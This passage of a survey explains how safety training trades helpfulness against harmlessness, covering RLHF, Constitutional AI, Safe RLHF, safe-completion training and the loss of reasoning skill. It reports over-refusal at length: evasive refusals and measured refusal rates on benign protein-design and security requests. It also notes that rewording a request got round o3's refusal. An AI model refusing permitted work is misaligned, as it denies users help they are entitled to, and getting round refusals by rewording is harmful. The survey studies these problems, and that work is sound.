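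Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so can apply a different standard to each. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of what models forget when they train on one goal after another, supports this explanation. In the core parts of the two sets, fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts overlap, and no pair of answers has opposite labels. The sets therefore require different responses to different requests, and a model that can tell the requests apart can satisfy both.

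Training small models to be both helpful and harmless seems to be hard. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons most active for each goal and found that the two groups shared nearly half their neurons. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons from a specialised model, trained for one goal, into a mixed model, trained for both, the mixed model shifted towards the specialised model's goal. They also report that mixed models kept only about 60 per cent of the correct choices that at least one specialised model had made. That figure exaggerates the loss, because if two specialised models always disagree, one of them will be right about every pair of answers, even if neither can distinguish better answers from worse ones.

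### Gains in large models

Bai and colleagues also checked whether RLHF had reduced general ability. They gave models of seven sizes seven standard tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, both before and after RLHF. The small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at answering without worked examples, and stayed about the same when given some. Results on a Python programming test were similar, although the feedback contained hardly any code.

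The gain probably came from the extra training, not the requirement to be harmless. RLHF teaches a model to follow instructions, which the baseline had not been trained to do. On the programming test, adding a few examples to the prompt improved the baseline slightly more than RLHF did. The comparison also doesn't show how equally safe models differ in performance, since the baseline had no safety training.

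Model size clearly mattered, but the small models were also at a disadvantage because nearly all the training feedback was on the largest model's answers, which were unlike their own.

### How the raters' choices led to evasiveness

Some of the project's early chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to every slightly sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

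Much of this is explained by how the raters chose between answers. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two answers, so it scored very well on harmlessness. It is also easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request, whereas learning to write helpful answers takes longer. Training therefore pushed harmlessness to an extreme while helpfulness could still improve a lot.

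The raters also continued each conversation with the more harmful answer, so the conversations got worse from turn to turn and gave the models few examples of good replies. The models learned what to avoid but not what a skilful reply looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, as a hostage negotiator might. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that future raters choose the best answer instead of the worst.

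In a later audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that raters had chosen as the more harmless ones, and found that good examples were rare.

| What the preferred answer did | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons, or explained the problem | 11.8% |
| Failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
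| Gave harmful content, but less harmful than the alternative | 43.7% |

The auditors did the labelling themselves, and another team might apply the labels differently. But a model trained on these choices would mostly learn that failing to answer is safe, or that a harmful answer is acceptable if a worse one exists. Chehbouni and colleagues object that later papers presented some of the dataset's limitations as an inevitable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

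### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) then kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a language model's judgements, based on 16 short written principles.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. For example, if someone wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, the model may first recommend an app, then revise its answer to warn that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A fresh model then learns from the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the less harmful of each pair. A preference model learns from 182,831 AI labels produced this way and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.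 Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of the old and new models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. At any given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models had higher harmlessness scores than the models trained on human harmlessness labels, and they were almost never evasive. The comparison holds helpfulness equal instead of safety, but it still shows that the older models were inside the frontier and that part of their performance loss was avoidable.

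The largest models in the comparison were the same size and were trained on the same prompts with the same reinforcement learning settings, so the improvement came mainly from the labels and the rewritten answers. The amount of data may also have helped, since the AI produced about four times as many harmlessness comparisons as people had in the earlier project.

A change in the evaluation also favoured the new models. In earlier tests, crowdworkers chose the more harmless of two answers, but the researchers now told them to prefer the less evasive one when both were equally harmless. The older models had learned to be evasive under the old instructions, so they lost points under the new ones. Their lower "harmlessness" score therefore partly reflects how they refused, rather than any danger in their answers.

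Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness remained. A preference model trained only on helpfulness gave successive revisions of answers to provocative prompts lower and lower scores, as expected when the user wants help with something harmful. Training for too long also made some models overly harsh, or led them to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues reduced such extremes by rewording the principles and limiting how confident the AI's labels could be. Later methods such as safe-completion training go further by rewarding any help the model can safely give.

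### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) changed both the labels and the optimiser. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Seventy annotators marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud or self-harm. They then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised guide is a more helpful answer than a refusal, but a more harmful one. An annotator who can give only one verdict on the two answers has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different annotators will weigh them differently. When annotators ranked answers separately on each goal, they agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall verdict.

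A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a score above zero. Training then uses the Lagrangian method to

maximise the average of R, subject to (the average of C) + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require C ≤ 0 for every answer, but found this too difficult to enforce, so they limited only the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors with stricter requirements. One demands high statistical confidence in the model's safety, and another constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

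After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the Elo scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness had risen.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

The gains in the first row mean that people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. These figures don't measure how much the safety constraint reduced performance, because the two models weren't equally safe and Alpaca had none of the new training. The right baseline would be the same model trained for helpfulness alone.

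*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) includes such a baseline and a newer constrained method called PbCRL. The win rates are against the model before RLHF.

| Method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no harm limit | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 |

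Safe RLHF earned a higher reward than unconstrained PPO, even though PPO had only reward to maximise. PPO was therefore a weak baseline, and how much the harm limit reduces reward remains unknown. PPO also became more harmless without any harm model, which suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness partly overlap. PbCRL did better than Safe RLHF on both goals, so Safe RLHF hadn't reached the best possible trade-off either.

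Dai and colleagues ran two experiments to find out where their improvement came from. In the first, annotators gave only one overall verdict on the same first-round answers. Ordinary RLHF with these labels clearly improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. This comparison changes both the labels and the optimiser at once.

To isolate the effect of the optimiser, the second experiment kept the same reward and cost models but gave harm a fixed weight. The researchers tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adjustable weight did. In theory, some fixed weight should lead to each point on the frontier, as the proof about constrained reinforcement learning showed for simulated robots. The fixed weights may therefore have done worse because of how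 the models learned, or because nobody tried a better weight.

### The conflict that remains

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports that in BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two labels favour different answers in more than half of the pairs. Each label only compares the two answers in a pair, and a third answer might be better than both on both goals, so these conflicts don't prove that there is a real trade-off. The study has the model write such answers itself and then learn from them.

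The share of conflicting pairs also poorly predicts how much a model must give up. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) trained a model only on the conflicting pairs for other combinations of goals. In one case, even this produced no trade-off, because the scores for the two goals were still highly correlated. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that conflicting pairs can do damage that is easy to avoid. As conflicts became more common, training on all the data gave much worse results, but training on a filtered selection held up well.

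In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots of nearly equal safety. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. For each prompt, they sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers and paired a good, safe answer with a bad one, choosing an unsafe one where possible. They then trained on safety and helpfulness either one after the other or together. Other AI systems judged the results.

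| Training | Harmless answers | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 47% | 50% |
| Helpfulness only | 30% | 68% |
| Safety only | 90% | 36% |
| One after the other (three versions) | 97.5–99.8% | 34–46% |
| Together (three versions) | 99.4–99.6% | 53–54% |

For the same number of sampled answers, training on both goals together scored 8 to 19 points higher on helpfulness than training on them in sequence, and about the same or slightly higher on harmlessness. Some of that gain may be chance, since the results of training in sequence varied widely and in no clear order. But joint training did better in all three comparisons, so the training schedule probably caused part of the loss in helpfulness.

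The jointly trained models' win rate on helpfulness was still about 14 points lower than that of the model trained for helpfulness alone, and sampling more answers didn't help. Huang and colleagues blame the prompts. On purely dangerous questions, more than 30 per cent of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, however many they sampled. They rewrote the prompts to combine a dangerous request with one that allows a useful answer, which raised the average score by 4.6 per cent. The gain suggests that the original data contained too few answers that were both safe and useful, but it doesn't show that a purely dangerous request has such an answer.

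Other methods also leave some conflict between the two goals. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) calculates a separate set of changes to the model's weights for each goal and adds them in adjustable amounts. The two sets of changes had partly similar directions and the overall trade-off was small, but increasing harmlessness did not always increase helpfulness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tested a new method on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. With a high weight on harmlessness, the method produced answers that were much more helpful but slightly less harmless than those from other methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the answers were equally harmless.

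The clearest case of a persistent conflict between safety and helpfulness is in AI agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), every training set-up, including training for both goals at once, fell along roughly the same line, on which more safety meant less helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Yet some models in the training data scored highly on both, often by using tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options without acting on any of them. This strategy usually earned a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score. Much of the conflict therefore looks avoidable, even though none of the training set-ups avoided it.

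Raters who want different things create another kind of conflict. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. Better instructions can reduce the first kind, and the higher agreement in Safe RLHF suggests that asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately does too. Even so, the Safe RLHF annotators disagreed in about a third of cases. When they disagreed because of different values, better labelling would not have produced an answer that satisfied them all.

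## Refusing a request versus answering it safely

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests learns a *refusal boundary*, answering requests on one side in full and declining those on the other. This works for openly harmful requests, but a dual-use request could belong on either side. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes *safe-completion* training, a different method that OpenAI published in August 2025 and had used to train GPT-5. This method replaces refusal training's focus on what the user seems to want with a focus on what the answer would help someone do.

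In their main example, a user asked which battery, wire length and current would reliably ignite a small fireworks charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, worked out the numbers. But o3 refused a request for the same information that began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" (a pyrogen is a material often used in fireworks). An attacker could therefore get the instructions by rewording the request, and an honest user could be refused because of an unlucky choice of words.

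### Rewarding the answer

OpenAI has a written policy for each category of risk, such as illicit behaviour or private data. Both o3 and GPT-5 learned these policies in two stages. In the first stage, a model writes sample answers with the relevant policy in front of it, and the model in training learns to produce such answers without seeing the policy. For o3, the sample answers either complied or refused. For GPT-5, they took one of three forms:

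- a *direct answer*, if the request is harmless
- a *safe-completion*, which gives general guidance without usable instructions, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it
- a *refusal with redirection*, which briefly explains the refusal and suggests something safer, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models give each answer a score between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is

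r = h × s

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but not detailed instructions. Four possible answers compare as follows, using invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
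|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The instructions lose nearly all their reward because they are unsafe, and the bare refusal does too because it is useless. The overview gets the highest reward, although it is neither the most helpful answer nor the safest.

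However, this formula is not a strict safety limit, so the model can learn to commit a mild violation if doing so makes its answer helpful enough. For example, an overview with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.63, which is higher than the safer version's 0.57.

The user's intentions still matter in one case, when someone openly says they want to hurt people. The policy then requires the model to decline, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

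### The experiments

To isolate the effect of the new method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, using a set-up like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. People used both of these products, but the two models differ in design, training data and general ability as well as in safety training.

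The test consisted of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and checked whether each answer broke the policy. It then rated the answer's helpfulness from 1 to 4:

- 1 for a bare refusal or an irrelevant answer
- 2 for safety advice that doesn't help with the task
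- 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative
- 4 for a full answer

The researchers averaged these ratings over safe answers only, so a model couldn't gain points for dangerous help. The table gives the change from refusal training to safe-completion training.

| Prompts | Matched models, safety | Matched models, helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5, safety | o3 to GPT-5, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
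| Benign | About equal | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About equal | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour slightly less safe. But in both comparisons, the unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less dangerous than those from refusal-trained models.

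A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including harmless ones that looked suspicious. The matched models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. The grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

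Human reviewers also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three to five reviewers judged each pair, using their own idea of safety because OpenAI didn't show them its policy.

| Model | Safe answers | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
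| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the matched pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

### How much of the gain is real

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short summary of the research, concludes that safe-completion training substantially improves both safety and helpfulness. The biggest gain in helpfulness is on malicious prompts, and part of it comes from the rating scale. A model that correctly refuses a would-be poisoner in one sentence gets 1, the lowest rating. If it adds some safety advice, it gets 2, though the user still gets none of the help they wanted. Safe-completion training also rewarded the model for offering alternatives, which count as helpful on this scale, while refusal training did not.

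Better refusals have some value. Someone who asks how to steal earbuds may benefit from a warning, and the grader tended to classify arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. But legitimate users lose performance mostly on benign and dual-use prompts, where the matched models differed only slightly.

The content policy on illicit behaviour also changed. The old policy required the model to refuse any request that too closely resembled one for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy forbids only answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. In the warehouse example, this change corresponds to replacing a broad rule with a narrower one, while safe-completion training corresponds to improving the method of following the rule.

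Yuan and colleagues do not state whether the refusal-trained model in the matched pair learned the old policy or the new one. They describe the training strategy as the only intended difference between the models, which suggests that both learned the new policy, but they also present the policy change as part of their method. If the refusal-trained model learned the old policy, it would have refused some requests that the new one allows, and part of the gain would come from the policy change. Training a third model to refuse under the new policy would settle the question. The loss is avoidable in either case, provided the new policy is as safe as the old one. The human ratings support that assumption, since reviewers who saw neither policy rated the new answers at least as safe.

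Averaging helpfulness over only the safe answers causes a different problem, because two models' averages can then cover different prompts. Suppose two models each receive 60 harmless requests and 40 dangerous ones, and a perfect answer scores 4 while a refusal scores 1. Both models answer the harmless requests perfectly. One refuses the dangerous requests and averages 2.8. The other gives dangerous instructions for all 40, but those answers are excluded as unsafe, so it averages 4.

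In OpenAI's study, this effect probably worked against the new method on dual-use prompts. The safe-completion model gave more safe answers, and many of the extra answers were probably partial answers to difficult requests. These would lower its average, while the refusal-trained model's unsafe answers to the same requests were left out of its average. The human comparison avoids this problem because reviewers compared both models' answers to the same prompts. However, its results combine all three kinds of intent, so they don't show how much of the extra help reached legitimate users.

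The matched model with the new training was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts and no less safe on either, which is good evidence that some of the loss was avoidable. How much was avoidable remains uncertain.

### What a professional loses

GPT-5 declined to give numbers for the fireworks question. It recommended consulting fire-safety standards and the manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit template without values. A licensed pyrotechnician who got a complete calculation from o3 would have to look up the figures with GPT-5.

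The helpfulness averages don't include this loss. The new policy counts a complete calculation as unsafe, so o3's average would exclude its answer, leaving nothing to compare GPT-5's vaguer answer with.

As with the question about nerve agents, the chatbot can't tell a professional from an attacker. If the figures would help someone build a bomb, the pyrotechnician's loss is unavoidable unless GPT-5 can check who is asking. But if anyone could find them as easily in a data sheet, withholding them protects nobody, and the loss is avoidable. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much such an answer adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

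Users prefer a full answer to a partial one, but they mind a partial answer much less than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers assigned 480 people a harmless or harmful motive for making requests and had them judge the replies. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, though people liked full answers best whatever their assigned motive. These partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. Users might react less favourably to GPT-5's partial answers, which include an open statement of what is being withheld.

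### Whether partial answers are safe

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks. Each task had a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Unsafe answers scored zero for helpfulness instead of being excluded, so every model's average covered the same prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, with 0.56 out of 1 across all three versions and 0.63 on the dual-use version.

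The safety of the dual-use answers depended on what kind of help the model gave.

| Kind of answer | Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Full answer to the original request | 52% |
| General answer on the same subject | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19% |

Leaving out the steps often did not make an answer safe, because a general explanation can still reveal a weak point or a strategy. If someone asks how thieves get into cars, it may be safer to explain in detail how an owner can secure a car than to outline the thieves' methods. But the models were free to answer either way and may have given general answers to the riskier requests, so the type of answer might not explain the whole difference. An AI grader judged how harmful the answers were, and it tended to underestimate the harm in dual-use answers when checked against human ratings.

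Judging the answer also hasn't removed the sensitivity to wording that o3 showed. On average, the models answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in only 53 per cent of cases. In another 25 per cent, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the requests it had answered unsafely, it often recognised that they called for a limited answer or a refusal. Many of its failures were therefore in carrying out the policy, and better training might fix them.

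Models lost little helpfulness when they answered safely. When the answers to the benign and dual-use versions of a task were both safe, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower on helpfulness. This figure excludes tasks for which a model failed to find a safe answer, and some of those tasks may have no answer that is both safe and useful.

### Over-refusal in newer models

Tests of *over-refusal*, declining requests that would have been safe to answer, predate GPT-5. *OR-Bench* (2024) tested 32 models with 80,000 prompts and called refusal "a false binary" because a reply can avoid both refusal and harm. Later tests show that over-refusal is still common in some fields.

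In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 research prompts about protein design. Each task came in three versions that differed mainly in the target, such as a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous bacterium, or a toxin. They also tested 15 plainly harmful prompts that any safe model should refuse.

| Model | Benign, refused | Dual-use, refused | Dual-use, partly answered | Plainly harmful, refused |
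|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4% | 17% | 64% | 96% |

Grok refused far fewer benign prompts than GPT-5.5 and nearly as many dual-use ones, so most of GPT-5.5's benign refusals look avoidable. From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, benign refusals more than doubled, while the other two refusal rates were already as high as they could go. The stricter model might be harder to deceive with a disguised request, but this test didn't measure that. Refusing a dual-use prompt isn't always right, since the prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment.

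GPT-5.5 gave few partial answers, but Weidener and colleagues used the companies' public interfaces, where a separate filter can block a request regardless of how the model was trained. The result therefore doesn't show that safe-completion training failed.

In computer security, refusals often depend on vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2 per cent of requests. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of equivalent requests without them. If the requests ask for the same thing, the additional refusals make nobody safer. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such requests by their technical content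 instead. Its criteria include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it.

The over-refusal rate a test measures also depends on how it counts partial answers. *OPIUM* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's internal activity, raised a small model's rate of full answers on one over-refusal test to 61 per cent. The rate was 94 per cent when safe partial answers were included. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of conversations about mental health, counts a reply that steers the user towards another topic as a refusal, even if the model's developers would call it a safe completion.

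Studies also disagree about whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) concludes that current training can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, so models that refuse more of the harmful prompts also refuse more of the harmless ones. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found practically no correlation between safety violations and over-refusal among 72 models that controlled a simulated care robot (ρ = −0.10). Many of the models with the fewest violations refused no more harmless instructions than the others, so a low violation rate didn't require frequent over-refusal on that task.

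## Safety training and the loss of reasoning skill

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and it can also make the model worse at unrelated tasks, such as algebra or programming. All of a model's skills depend on the same set of numbers, called weights, and safety training changes these weights to make the desired answers more likely. If none of the safety examples contains algebra, nothing in the training corrects a change that happens to make the model worse at algebra. Researchers call this loss of skill *catastrophic forgetting*, and other kinds of further training also cause it.

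### Early remedies

In 2022, OpenAI found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. OpenAI reduced the declines by mixing GPT-3's original training task, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Lin and colleagues proposed another remedy, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF.

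In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, neither averaging the weights nor mixing in general examples recovered the skills lost in safety training without reducing safety. Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 safety examples raised its safety score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 45 to 90, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 57.3. Averaging the weights recovered 63 per cent of the IFEval loss but gave up 52 per cent of the safety gain. Mixing in 10,000 general examples restored the model's recall of facts, but its IFEval score fell further, its StrongREJECT score dropped to 70, and training took more than twice as long.

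### The Safety Tax study

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Training a model to do this often makes it less safe, so developers may add safety training afterwards. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this safety training affects reasoning. The study trained three reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on two data sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. Every answer in the DirectRefusal data set was a fixed, short thought followed by a refusal. The SafeChain data set included long reasoning before each answer.

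The table shows results for the reasoning model s1.1-32B. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school pupils, GPQA is a set of PhD-level science questions, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
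| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers and left the model worse at mathematics than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain did much less damage but left the model almost twice as harmful as the original Qwen. The AIME figures are imprecise because the competition has only 30 questions, so a drop of 10 points means three more wrong answers. But the loss is real, since the GPQA and MATH-500 scores also fell.

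Training on DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop thinking early on every question, even harmless ones. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning skill, so short reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples do less damage if they resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and training on them lowered the GPQA score of the DeepSeek model in their study by only 1 point. It also made that model only slightly safer, reducing harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent.

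The third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The drop in GPQA score was therefore not a trade-off for greater safety.

### Low-rank updates

Ordinary training can change every entry of a weight matrix independently. A *low-rank update* (LoRA) keeps the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

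W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a full update has 16 million parameters, while a rank-1 update has 8,000. A rank-1 update also responds to only one direction in the layer's input, so it doesn't change the layer's output for inputs perpendicular to that direction.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested LoRA safety training on three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used DirectRefusal, the dataset that had damaged reasoning most in the Safety Tax study. Full training changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, but a rank-1 update, which uses only one direction, made the models about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14-billion model lost slightly on coding and the 8-billion model on AIME, while the 7-billion model improved. They did not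 test the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included jailbreaks but tested ordinary chatbots. For Qwen2.5-7B, it compared a low-rank update with training all the weights, each with and without general examples in the training data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

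| Training | MATH-500 | MMLU | Harmful answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 70.4% | 40.1% |
| All weights, safety data only | 60.4% | 67.2% | 0.1% |
| All weights, safety and general data | 61.4% | 68.8% | 16.3% |
| Low-rank, safety data only | 70.2% | 69.5% | 7.8% |

The low-rank model was safer and more capable than the model trained on mixed data, so at least 8.8 of the 9.8 points that mixed training lost on MATH-500 were avoidable. The comparison with safety-only training is less clear, because the low-rank model still gave more harmful answers. For Llama 3.1-8B the two were nearly equal in safety, with harmful answer rates of 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. Full training reduced its MATH-500 score from 45.8 to 32.6, while the low-rank update reduced it only to 45.6. The largest remaining loss on MMLU was 3.5 points, for Mistral-7B.

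Some of the apparent forgetting in these results is over-refusal. After full training on safety data alone, Llama scored 9 per cent on MMLU, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only forgotten the facts would still pick an option. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that the model often refused harmless questions.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the weight update and the main directions of the original weights was typically below 0.1 for low-rank training and above 0.4 for full training. The low-rank updates were larger in most layers, so an update's direction seems to matter more than its size.

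But low-rank training doesn't always work. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no benefit on a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters. They expected this because, in their simplified mathematical model, the damage shrinks as the skill to be kept spreads over more directions, and they suppose that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does. That explanation fits poorly with Mou and colleagues' good results on larger chatbots. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, two stages of low-rank safety training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 64 to 29, more than full training did.

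### Removing the harmful part of each step

A low-rank update may avoid the directions a skill needs, but nothing forces it to. *Orthogonal gradient projection*, the method that *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes, finds some of those directions and removes them from every training step. A *gradient* lists how fast an error measure, or loss, rises as each weight rises, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g is the gradient of the safety loss and u is the gradient of a loss on general examples, scaled to length 1, the method replaces g with

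g − (g · u) u

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (5, 0) and u = (−0.6, 0.8), where u comes from mathematics problems. Then g · u = −3, and the projected gradient is

(5, 0) + 3 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.4)

With a step size of 0.1, the two methods change the losses by approximately these amounts:

| Method | Change in the two weights | Mathematics loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
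| Ordinary step | (−0.50, 0) | +0.30 | −2.50 |
| Projected step | (−0.32, −0.24) | 0 | −1.60 |

The projected step leaves mathematics performance unchanged and still makes 64 per cent of the unprojected step's progress on safety. If the two gradients had pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projected gradient would have been zero and the model could not have become safer this way. A model with billions of weights has far more perpendicular directions to choose from. The gradients change as the weights change, so the result holds only for small steps and the method recalculates u every few steps. It uses two reference gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each calculated from 100 to 200 examples.

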